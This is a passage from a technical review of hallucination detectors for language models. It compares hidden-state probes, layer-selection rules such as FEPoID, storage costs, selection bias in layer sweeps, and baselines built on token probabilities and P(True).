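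Sharma and colleagues tested LOTUS and ACT-ViT on the same responses, with different questions in the training and test sets. They also replaced the random forest in LOTUS with logistic regression, the classifier in an ordinary error probe. The table gives the pooled AUROC.

| Model | Dataset | ACT-ViT | LOTUS | LOTUS with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | NQ-Open | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
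| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TyDiQA-GP | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TyDiQA-GP | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

LOTUS clearly beats ACT-ViT in four of the eight cases, roughly matches it in two, and scores lower on TriviaQA for both models. With logistic regression instead of a random forest, LOTUS scores lower than ACT-ViT in seven of the eight. On two of the datasets, changing the classifier changes the score by up to 0.10. Much of LOTUS's success therefore comes from the random forest, so it would be unfair to credit its treatment of tokens with the whole difference between LOTUS and a linear probe.

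The maxima and percentiles themselves matter little. On TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, Sharma and colleagues replaced them with plain averages over all tokens, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.01 for both models. They also divided each response into two, four or eight consecutive parts to keep some information about token order. With maxima and percentiles, dividing the responses never raised the AUROC by more than 0.004.

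This seems to conflict with the results of Yocam and colleagues, whose probe did worse on averaged tokens than on the last one. But LOTUS uses several layers and a more flexible classifier, and Sharma and colleagues capped responses at 64 tokens, which limits how much averaging can dilute the signal. Their results show that different ways of pooling perform alike, but they did not test a probe at a single token, so we don't know whether pooling beats one well-chosen position.

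Taking the maximum value across tokens can also make a detector sensitive to response length. The largest value among 60 tokens will usually exceed the largest among six, even if nothing in the longer response is wrong. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, the detector can gain AUROC from length alone. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove this problem, because those answers can also differ in length.

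### What the extra input costs

All these detectors need far more input than a single-position probe. For a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, a 64-token response requires roughly the following storage during training:

| Detector | Input kept for each response | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | one token at one layer | 8 KB |
| CLAP | one token at 32 layers | 0.26 MB |
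| LOTUS | summaries at nine layers | 0.35 MB |
| HaMI | 64 tokens at one layer | 0.52 MB |
| ACT-ViT, 20 positions | 8 by 20 grid | 1.3 MB |
| ACT-ViT, 100 positions | 8 by 100 grid | 6.6 MB |
| No reduction | 64 tokens at 32 layers | 16.8 MB |

These differences add up over a large training set. For the 99,600 responses to TriviaQA questions, Sharma and colleagues report 106 to 122 GB for ACT-ViT with 20 positions and 29 to 33 GB for LOTUS, depending on the language model.

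The larger grid improved ACT-ViT's scores somewhat. For Qwen on TyDiQA-GP, using 100 positions raised the pooled AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 and the within-question AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85. LOTUS still led with 0.88 on both measures, but by less than it had with the smaller grid.

Once a detector is in use, it can score a response and discard the hidden states, so storing them is mainly a burden during training. But default HaMI must still generate extra answers for every new question.

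### The missing comparison with the exact answer

The natural baseline for these methods is a simple probe at the exact answer tokens, the position with the strongest known signal. The experiments on first-sentence truncation, HaMI, CLAP and LOTUS don't include this baseline, and neither does Sharma and colleagues' test of ACT-ViT. Their results therefore show improvements only over other detectors, including last-token probes in several cases.

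Comparing scores from different studies can't show whether the simpler rule of probing at the end of the first sentence works better than probing at the exact answer tokens. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' probe at the exact answer tokens scored 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports 0.88 at the end of the first sentence. But the two studies' last-token probes differ far more, at about 0.71 and 0.85. The studies used different prompts, length limits and classifiers, which could easily change scores by more than 0.03.

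A fair test would use the same responses, labels and split of questions for every method. A language model would extract the answer in the same way whether it was correct or wrong, and the exact-answer probe would use the same type of classifier as the other methods. If the other methods matched the exact-answer probe, their advantage would be that they don't need the extraction step. If they did better, the rest of the response would contain useful information that the answer tokens lack.

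A detector that can use every token has access to everything the exact-answer probe uses, so with unlimited training data it should do at least as well. With only a few thousand examples, it could do worse, because the extra tokens give it more opportunities to learn accidental patterns. The small gains from learned selection suggest that access to more tokens does not guarantee a large improvement.

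### Long outputs with many claims

A biography or a summary may contain dozens of claims, and there is no single answer to locate. One score for the whole text also becomes less useful. If a text makes 20 independent claims and each is correct with probability 0.95, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A detector that flags most such texts could be right most of the time without helping anyone find the mistake.

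Methods that work on short answers can also miss a brief error in a long text, such as one false three-token name in a 400-token biography. First-sentence truncation cuts the name unless it is in the opening sentence. HaMI would average the 41 highest token scores, only three of which would come from the name. If those three scored 1 and the other 38 scored 0.1, the average would be 0.17, barely above the 0.1 of a text with no error. The 95th percentiles in LOTUS would hardly change either, because 20 of the 400 tokens lie above that threshold. Its maxima could still reflect the error but would not show where it was. ACT-ViT with 100 positions could preserve the location to within about four tokens, although it outputs one score for the whole text.

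Token-level detectors score every token. Because attention is causal, they can work while the model is still writing. The main difficulty is getting training data, because annotators must mark which words are false instead of grading the whole response.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) tests hallucination detectors on Natural Questions and CNN news articles, with labels for individual response tokens. It compares logistic probes at layers 24, 28 and 32 with a detector that passes information between tokens along the model's attention links. The layer 24 probe was the best of the three on every reported measure, but the attention-based detector beat them all, even when it used no hidden states. In this setting, a token's links to the surrounding text appear at least as informative as its own hidden state.

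Scoring every token also leaves open which scores within a false phrase to trust. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* found that the first token of a false span is easier to detect than the later ones when using the entropy of the model's output, but it may not be the best token for a hidden-state probe.

A detector that responds mainly to first tokens would mark only the beginning of each error. *UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that describe images, where earlier detectors often catch only part of a false span or miss it completely.

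How much a missed token matters depends on the scoring method. Suppose a false name has five tokens and the detector flags only the first. A token-level score counts one hit and four misses, while an entity-level score counts the whole name as found. Token-level scores also give more weight to long names than to short ones, even if a reader would consider both errors equally serious.

An entity-level detector gives one score to each name, date or number. A simple version takes the highest score among the entity's tokens:

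$$s(E) = \max_{t \in E} f(h_t),$$

where $E$ is the set of tokens in the entity. This applies HaMI's approach to a few tokens at a time, so a false name no longer has to compete with hundreds of unrelated words. Finding entities is also easier than finding the answer to a question, because the software only has to recognise names and numbers, without deciding which of them matters.

But some errors contain no false entity. "Hartford has never been the capital of Connecticut" names a real city and a real state, and the mistake is in the word "never".

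## Which layers carry the signal, and how should one be chosen?

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of token. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a time, using the same answers and tokens. On TyDiQA-GP, the AUROC was 0.765 with the embeddings and 0.882 with the best layer.

### Where layer sweeps peak

A layer sweep trains one probe per layer and compares their scores. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) swept the layers of three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They mainly propose a probe that adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, but they also report which layers worked best for probes reading just before the answer and at its end.

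The table compares their results with those of other studies. Layers count from the input, and depth is the layer's number divided by the total. Mrykhin and Malykh's figures are medians over their three datasets. Kossen and colleagues joined five adjacent layers for each probe, so their rows give a range. Those rows show the probes they trained on correctness as a comparison for probes trained on semantic entropy.

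| Study | Model and number of layers | Where the probe reads | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | four models, 32 | each token | middle to later | – |
| Yocam and colleagues | OPT-125M, 12 | end of a supplied answer | 6 | 50% |
| Yocam and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, 32 | end of a supplied answer | 15 | 47% |
| Yocam and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct, 32 | end of a supplied answer | 16 | 50% |
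| Yocam and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 32 | end of a supplied answer | 17 | 53% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-0.6B, 28 | before or after the answer | 19 | 68% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-8B, 36 | before or after the answer | 25 | 69% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B, 64 | before the answer | 53 | 83% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B, 64 | after the answer | 57 | 89% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 28 | maxima over the answer's tokens | 18 | 64% |
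| Kossen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 32 | end of a short answer | 12–16 | 38–50% |
| Kossen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 32 | end of a short answer | 18–22 | 56–69% |
| Kossen and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 32 | end of a short answer | 25–29 | 78–91% |
| Kossen and colleagues | Llama-2-70B, 80 | end of a short answer | 75–79 | 94–99% |
| Kossen and colleagues | Llama-2-70B, 80 | end of a full sentence | 76–80 | 95–100% |
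| Kossen and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, 80 | end of a full sentence | 31–35 | 39–44% |

The description "middle layers" fits about half of these rows. It is useful as a warning against reading the earliest layers or defaulting to the last one, but it is too imprecise for choosing a specific layer.

The other rows don't support Yocam and colleagues' suggestion that a peak near half depth is a structural property of models that generate text one token at a time. They based it on their four models, which all peak there. But Phi-3-mini peaks at layer 17 in their study and at layers 25 to 29 in Kossen and colleagues', although both studies probed the end of an answer. The two studies used different questions, and Yocam and colleagues supplied the answers instead of letting the model write them. If such differences can move the peak by about ten layers, it isn't a fixed property of the model.

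Llama-2-70B is an exception in the other direction, with its best correctness probes in the last few layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, detection can work best in early layers. Sharma and colleagues ran their detector, LOTUS, on different windows of nine layers, numbered from zero. On TruthfulQA, layers 3 to 11 gave the best AUROC, 0.916, compared with 0.894 for the window they had chosen (15 to 23) and 0.878 for the last nine layers. On TyDiQA-GP, layers 7 to 15 did best, with 0.856, compared with 0.825 for the chosen window and 0.795 for the last nine layers.

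The best depth also varies by dataset. After the answer, Mrykhin and Malykh's median best depth is 68% for TriviaQA, 69% for GSM8K and 89% for MedQA, compared with 58%, 69% and 83% before the answer. Each median covers only three models, and on MedQA the linear probe for the smallest model scored 0.514, so close to chance that the choice of "best" layer for that model is mostly random.

Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting back from the last layer instead of using relative depth, but this doesn't give a rule that works everywhere either. When probed after the answer, their three models peak at fairly similar distances from the end (9, 11 and 7 layers), whereas the median distance for a dataset ranges from 3 layers for MedQA to 15 for TriviaQA.

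### How flat is the peak?

The exact layer matters less if its neighbours do nearly as well. Sharma and colleagues' sweep of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covers every layer. For each one, they took maxima over the answer's tokens, as in LOTUS, compressed the result to 64 features and trained a logistic regression. They kept all answers to a question in the same fold of the cross-validation. A selection of layers shows the pattern:

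| Layer, numbered from 0 | TyDiQA-GP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.765 | 0.823 |
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 0.796 | 0.862 |
| 8 | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| 12 | 0.851 | 0.857 |
| 15 | 0.873 | 0.866 |
| 17 | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| 23 | 0.840 | 0.848 |
| 27 (last) | 0.833 | 0.834 |

On TyDiQA-GP, scores peak clearly in layers 15 to 23, which average 0.868, about 0.10 above the embeddings. Seven of the 28 layers score within 0.02 of the best. Scores on TruthfulQA are flatter, with 19 of the 28 layers within 0.02 of the best. Layer 17 scores highest there, but layer 8 is only 0.004 behind, so reporting the best layer alone would reveal very little about where the signal is.

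The score on the embeddings is more surprising. An embedding depends only on its token, so a classifier that reads the answer's embeddings has access to the words of the answer but not to the question. It still reaches 0.823 on TruthfulQA, so most of the detector's margin over chance on this dataset is available from the answer's vocabulary alone.

Kossen and colleagues noticed something similar with Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, where probes for semantic entropy scored very well even in early layers. They suspect that the probes detected yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to differ in meaning. A high score in the first few layers therefore suggests that a probe has found a surface clue, and a sweep across layers shows such a score without extra computation.

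Scores don't always change smoothly between layers near the peak. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* compares a chosen layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B with the three layers on either side. On TriviaQA, all seven logistic regressions score between 0.847 and 0.856. On PsiLoQA, a dataset that supplies a passage with each question, the chosen layer scores 0.885, the next one 0.792 and the one after that 0.856. The PsiLoQA test set has about 8,100 answers, so sampling error can't explain a drop of 0.09. The classifier probably fitted that layer badly, since the information is unlikely to disappear for one layer and then come back. A single low score in a sweep may therefore reflect the training of the probe more than the model itself.

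### Why scores rise and then fall

Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Following the notation of Zhang and colleagues with this report's indices, the update is

$$h_{l,t} = h_{l-1,t} + a_{l,t} + m_{l,t},$$

where $a_{l,t}$ is what attention adds and $m_{l,t}$ is what the layer's multilayer perceptron adds. Two neighbouring layers therefore share most of their content, which would explain why peaks are usually broad. It would also explain why joining layers helps so little. Yocam and colleagues combined the four best layers of each model, and the AUROC differed from that of the single best layer by at most 0.004, sometimes in the wrong direction.

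Scores are low in early layers because the embedding at "ford" contains nothing about Connecticut. Attention has to bring that information over from the question, and later layers have to compute whether the city fits the state. In interventions by Kumaran and colleagues, restoring the newline's hidden state worked best about halfway through Gemma's layers, which is consistent with this timing.

Zhang and colleagues offer a related account, based on their scores for how closely updates follow attention. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attention appears to drive the updates in the first four layers, and the multilayer perceptrons contribute most around layers 10 to 15. They think the model adds knowledge stored in its weights in these middle layers. If so, a probe would probably find little sign of missing knowledge in earlier layers. However, their measure shows which component drives an update,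 not what information the update contains.

They also trained a detector on these update measurements from all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and then removed one group of layers at a time:

| Layers used | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Without early layers (0–13) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Without middle layers (15–28) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
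| Without late layers (29–41) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Removing the middle layers hurts the detector most on three datasets, while on HaluEval removing the late layers hurts it more. Every removal lowers its performance, so the middle layers contain much of the useful information but not all. Because the detector doesn't read hidden states directly, this is indirect evidence about ordinary probes.

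The decline near the output is harder to explain. The usual explanation is that hidden states in the last layers increasingly reflect the token the model will write next. Kossen and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to explain why the best layers for their semantic entropy probes differed between short and long answers. The probes generally did better in later layers when answers averaged about 15 characters, but the best scores came more often from intermediate layers when answers averaged about 100 characters. They argue that the next token in a longer answer more often depends on grammar or word choice than on uncertainty about the answer's meaning.

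That contrast doesn't fully hold for probes that predict correctness. Kossen and colleagues' correctness probes for Llama-2-70B used the last few layers for both short and long answers. Mrykhin and Malykh asked for brief answers to TriviaQA and step-by-step solutions to GSM8K, yet the best layer depth for probes reading after the answer was almost the same. MedQA required only a letter and had the latest peak, which fits the contrast, but answer length can be only part of the explanation.

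The choice of layer also seems to depend on what the probe predicts. For short answers from Mistral-7B, Kossen and colleagues used layers 12 to 16 to predict correctness and layers 28 to 32 to predict semantic entropy, with the same answers and token position for both. Perhaps semantic entropy is easier to read near the output because it measures the spread of the model's possible answers, which the last layers help to determine. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

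*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* contrasts language models with a network trained to classify images, where a probe's accuracy on a different image classification task rises all the way to the last layer. That network's last layers prepare a classification, which is also what the probe has to produce, whereas a language model's last layers prepare a token. The contrast supports the usual account, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

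### Fixed layers and validation scores

The simplest method is to fix the layer in advance. This needs no search, so the choice can't depend on chance patterns in the data. But researchers don't agree on which layer to fix. Mrykhin and Malykh placed the untuned version of their probe at 60% of the model's depth. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, use 95% by default for a probe that detects false names, dates and citations in long texts.

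A fixed choice of layers can also suit one model better than another. Sharma and colleagues used layers 15 to 23 for both of their models. This window was close to the best for Qwen, but for LLaMA-3.1-8B it scored about 0.02 lower on TruthfulQA and 0.03 lower on TyDiQA-GP than the best window tested.

The obvious alternative is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. Timings in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* suggest that this is practical, although the paper calls a full evaluation of every candidate impractical because of the resources it requires. Once the hidden states were available, training small neural networks on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and computing their validation losses took about 30 seconds per dataset. Generating and grading 10,000 answers takes far longer, so a full sweep adds little time for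 anyone who has already done that work.

Testing every layer takes a lot of compute when each probe requires its own passes through the language model, as Mrykhin and Malykh's trainable input vectors do. Liang and Wang avoid a full sweep with Bayesian optimisation. They test three random layers, fit a curve with uncertainty estimates to the results, and use it to choose the next layer to test. They do this for five rounds, testing eight layers in total. They score each layer by the share of errors its probe catches on validation data when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

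Their search chose layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen model has only 28 layers, so "layer 29" makes sense only if the layers are numbered unusually, for example by counting the embedding as layer 1. Eight trials could also miss the best layer when the curve is as uneven as the one for PsiLoQA. The method's mathematical guarantee applies as the number of trials grows without limit, but a 32-layer model has only 32 candidates.

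### The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* proposes a rule for choosing a layer without correctness labels. The rule uses the geometry of the hidden states and picks the layer at the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID).

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate each point in a set. A curled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates locate any point on it. Similarly, hidden states of 4,096 numbers may be describable with far fewer coordinates.

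The study estimates this quantity from the distances between neighbouring points. For each answer $i$, it takes the hidden state at one layer and measures the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ to the nearest and second-nearest hidden states from other answers. The ratio is

$$\mu_i = \frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}.$$

If points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches to the second-nearest, so the chance that the ratio exceeds some value $m$ is

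$$P(\mu_i > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log P(\mu_i > m) = d \log m.$$

The second equation is a straight line with slope $d$. The estimator sorts the measured ratios, uses their ranks to estimate the probabilities and fits the line. The median ratio falls from $2^{1/2} \approx 1.41$ in two dimensions to $2^{1/20} \approx 1.04$ in 20 dimensions, because the distances to the two nearest neighbours become more nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows.

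The estimate usually peaks once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. The study hypothesizes that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the details of wording needed to predict the next token. FEPoID therefore locates the first peak, with a check to avoid small early bumps.

The check uses a horizon of $w$ layers. Starting from the input, the rule considers each local peak $\ell$ and rejects it only if both of these conditions hold:

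1. The estimate $w$ layers later is higher than at the peak.
2. The estimate rises at every step from layer $\ell+1$ to layer $\ell+w$.

If the model ends before layer $\ell+w$, the rule uses the last layer instead. It selects the first peak that survives, or the first peak overall if none does.

Suppose a ten-layer model has estimates of 8, 11, 10, 12, 15, 18, 17, 16, 19 and 22, and $w$ is 3. Layer 2 is a local peak, but the rule rejects it because the estimate rises steadily from layer 3 to layer 5 and passes 11. Layer 6 is the next peak. The estimate is higher at layer 9, but the rule keeps layer 6 because the estimate fell between layers 7 and 8. A rule that took the highest estimate would choose layer 10.

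The study compares FEPoID with validation loss, the highest intrinsic dimension and four other criteria:

- RankMe, a measure of how many directions the hidden states spread over, based on the singular values of the data
- curvature, the average angle by which the hidden state turns from one token to the next, with the smallest value preferred
- relative gradient norm, the size of the probe's training gradient relative to its weights
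- signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how consistent those gradients are

All of them choose a layer for the same kind of probe. These are the mean AUROC values over five question-answering datasets at the last generated token:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
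| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.711 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.702 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.648 |
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.701 | 0.670 | 0.610 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.724 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.632 | 0.615 | 0.636 |

A bad rule for choosing a layer can make a probe perform worse than a sampling baseline. Choosing the first peak in intrinsic dimension instead of the highest also makes a large difference. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension scores 0.618, while the layer FEPoID chooses scores 0.814.

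But validation loss is almost as good as FEPoID. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the averages are 0.7250 and 0.7253. FEPoID's largest lead in the table is less than 0.01, and validation loss does better for the smallest model. The two rules often choose the same layer, or layers with identical scores. When the scores differ, either rule can do better. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, validation loss scores 0.79 and FEPoID scores 0.75. With first-sentence truncation, FEPoID has the higher average for all five models, but never by more than 0.006.

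FEPoID does better on summaries. Averaged over two datasets, it beats validation loss by 0.608 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 0.771 to 0.712 for Mistral. The gain for Mistral is large enough to matter, though it may partly reflect a weakness of validation loss, which, unlike AUROC, penalises badly scaled probabilities as well as bad rankings. Choosing the layer with the highest validation AUROC would match the final measure more closely, but the study doesn't include that rule.

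There is also little evidence that the first peak marks a special semantic layer, since the chosen layer performs well but not much better than its neighbours. The study tested this on LLaMA-3.1-8B by training classifiers to detect sentences in which a random word had replaced a noun or verb. They scored 0.825 at the chosen layer and between 0.817 and 0.823 at the six neighbouring layers. Classifiers that sorted news articles by topic scored about 0.98 at all seven.

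FEPoID takes about 10 seconds per dataset to choose a layer, compared with 30 for validation loss. Saving 20 seconds matters little, and the final probe still needs labelled answers. FEPoID could be more useful when labels are scarce, because a small validation set might not show which of 32 layers is best. The study didn't test that case, since it had 1,000 validation answers for each question-answering dataset. FEPoID also requires a choice of $w$, which the study set to 7 for four models and 3 for the smallest.

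### The best cell of a sweep

When researchers compare scores across many layers, the highest is likely to be partly due to luck. If they use the same answers to pick the layer and to measure its AUROC, that luck inflates the AUROC they report.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for probes that detect nothing at all. With $n_w$ wrong and $n_c$ correct answers, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is

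$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_w + n_c + 1}{12\, n_w\, n_c}}.$$

For 650 test answers, half of them wrong, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{651}{12 \times 325 \times 325}} \approx 0.023.$$

A single useless probe would usually score between about 0.45 and 0.55. Now suppose that a researcher tries 32 layers at five token positions, which makes 160 probes. If their errors were independent, the highest of the 160 scores would be about 2.7 standard errors above the average, or

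$$0.50 + 2.7 \times 0.023 \approx 0.56.$$

A heatmap of pure noise would therefore have a "best cell" of 0.56, and a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the signal is strongest there.

Real probes aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. If the 160 probes behaved like ten independent ones, the best would score about 0.535. The inflation is usually smaller still for probes that work well. All layers are tested on the same answers, so an unusually easy test set raises every score together, and only the differences between layers can bias the selection. But the gains researchers argue about are often only 0.01 or 0.02, so even a small bias can matter.

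A separate set for choosing the layer removes the problem. The studies in this section, and two from earlier ones, differ in whether they use one:

| Study | How it sets the layer | Is selection separate from the final test? |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | best layer on validation data | yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | best layer on validation data | yes |
| *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* | several rules, applied to training and validation data | yes |
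| Mrykhin and Malykh | best layer for the linear probe on validation data | yes |
| Liang and Wang | search scored on validation data | yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | the same nine layers for every model and dataset | no selection for each test |
| Zhang and colleagues | all layers together | no selection needed |
| Kossen and colleagues | highest AUROC on the datasets used for training | no separate set described |
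| Yocam and colleagues | highest AUROC on the evaluation set | no |

Yocam and colleagues split 600 texts into three equal parts and used the 200 evaluation texts both to choose the best layer and to report its AUROC of up to 0.905. If half of those texts contained wrong answers, the standard error at that AUROC would be about 0.02. Selecting the best layer can't account for the whole result, because an AUROC near 0.90 is far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The location of the peak is less certain, since chance variation in 200 texts could easily move it by a few layers. The finding that all four models peak within a few percentage points of half depth depends on four of these uncertain locations.

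Choosing a layer on separate validation data doesn't make the choice certain, either. On a plateau like the one for TruthfulQA, a different validation set might lead to a choice ten layers away. The final AUROC would be almost the same and still a fair estimate of the probe's performance, but the layer number wouldn't reliably show where the model represents its errors.

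## How do these choices distort comparisons with token probabilities and stated confidence?

A token-probability score also requires a choice of position, since it can cover every token the model wrote or only those that state the answer. Orgad and colleagues tested both versions. The table below pairs each version with a probe at two positions, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The score is the lowest logit among the tokens it covers, and the numbers in brackets are AUROC values.

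| | Lowest logit in the whole output (0.63) | Lowest logit in the answer tokens (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last exact answer token (0.85) | probe leads by 0.22 | probe leads by 0.10 |
| Probe at the last generated token (0.71) | probe leads by 0.08 | probe trails by 0.04 |

All four cells use the same model, questions and labels. A study that placed its probe at the answer but scored the whole output for the baseline would report the lead of 0.22, and more than half of that lead would come from giving only the probe the answer's location.

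The baseline improves when it is scored only on the answer tokens, because the least likely word in a sentence often reflects a choice of style. In the Hartford response, the model could have written "old" or "attractive" instead of "iconic", so "iconic" may have the lowest logit whether or not the city is right. Scoring only "Hart" and "ford" removes the effect of that word choice. The baseline and the probe then both depend on the step that extracts the answer tokens.

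### Token probabilities across ten datasets

Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA is an unusually sensitive case. Averaged over all ten datasets, the probe leads in every pairing:

| Model | Probe at answer, logit over whole output | Both at answer | Probe at last token, logit over whole output | Probe at last token, logit at answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.207 | 0.183 | 0.122 | 0.098 |
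| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.275 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.189 | 0.166 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.219 | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.076 |

Giving the baseline the answer's location reduces the probe's average lead by 0.02 to 0.08, leaving a lead of 0.16 to 0.20. Unequal access to that location therefore explains only part of the probe's advantage in these experiments.

Moving the probe away from the answer can change which detector does better on an individual model and dataset. When both detectors use the answer tokens, the probe beats the lowest logit in all 40 combinations of model and dataset. When the probe uses the last generated token instead, and the lowest logit still comes from the answer, the probe loses in seven combinations and ties in one.

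The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. On TriviaQA, Movies and HotpotQA without documents, which test recall, the matched probe's lead over the better of the lowest logit and the lowest probability ranges from −0.01 to 0.10. On Winobias, Winogrande and NLI it ranges from 0.14 to 0.44, largely because the token scores there are close to chance. Low probability is a useful warning when a model is guessing a name, but much less so when it assigns high probability to the stereotypical profession in a Winobias sentence. A probe can learn to recognise that error from labelled examples.

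The one negative value is for base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where the lowest probability among the answer tokens scores 0.85 and the probe scores 0.84. Anyone who had located the answer could therefore detect errors just as well without the probe. The paper's main results table omits this case because it covers only the two instruction-tuned models and three datasets. The probe scores higher in every comparison in that table.

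How the baseline combines its tokens matters as much as which tokens it covers. For the same model and dataset, these are the scores from the same answer tokens:

| Summary of the answer tokens | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.55 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.84 could therefore lead "token probabilities" by 0.30 or trail them by 0.01, depending on the summary.

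Restricting the lowest-logit score to the answer tokens raises its AUROC in 26 of the 40 cases, leaves it unchanged in six and lowers it in eight. Six of those eight are on Winobias, Winogrande or NLI. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, AUROC falls from 0.59 to 0.53 on Winobias and from 0.61 to 0.48 on Winogrande. Perhaps the model's explanation of its choice contains signs of uncertainty that the chosen word lacks. The fairest position for a probe can differ from the strongest position for the baseline, and readers can't check for this if a study reports only one version of the baseline.

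On NLI with base Mistral-7B, the mean logit over the answer tokens has an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the probe, while the mean probability over the same tokens has an AUROC of 0.02. Reversing the sign of the mean probability would therefore detect errors almost perfectly. The three permitted labels may split into different numbers of tokens, in which case an average could reveal which label the model chose, and the errors may be concentrated in one label. If so, this baseline exploits the same kind of shortcut that can inflate a probe's score.

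### P(True) for a full response or a short answer

P(True) requires a similar choice, because the prompt can present either the model's full response or only the extracted answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues report 0.66 for the full response in their main table (0.68 in the appendix) and 0.74 for the extracted answer. Using the extracted answer reduces the lead over P(True) from 0.19 to 0.11 for the probe at the answer, and moves the last-token probe from 0.05 ahead of P(True) to 0.03 behind it.

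The effect is inconsistent elsewhere. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, P(True) scores 0.73 on TriviaQA with or without the short answer. The short answer raises that model's score from 0.60 to 0.76 on film reviews but lowers it from 0.71 to 0.67 on Natural Questions with documents. Averaged over ten datasets, it adds 0.03 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and less than 0.01 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The probe at the answer still outperforms P(True) by more than 0.25 on average.

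The probe outperformed the basic form of P(True), but Orgad and colleagues did not test the stronger variant, which also shows the model other sampled answers. P(True) also comes from a second pass in which the model processes a request to judge the answer, while the probe reads the original response. Testing a probe at the end of the judging prompt would show how much of the difference comes from that second pass.

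Researchers also use the name P(True) for a different question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model with "Are you able to answer the question correctly?" and uses its Yes or No response. This prompt contains no proposed answer, so the score can't distinguish "Hartford" from "New Haven". The score is most comparable to a probe at the end of the question, and comparing it with a probe at "ford" would be misleading.

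### Confidence stated before and after answering

A model can state its confidence before it answers, when it has only the question, or afterwards, when it can also assess its answer. Kale (2026) measured both in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* and paired each with a probe at the same stage.

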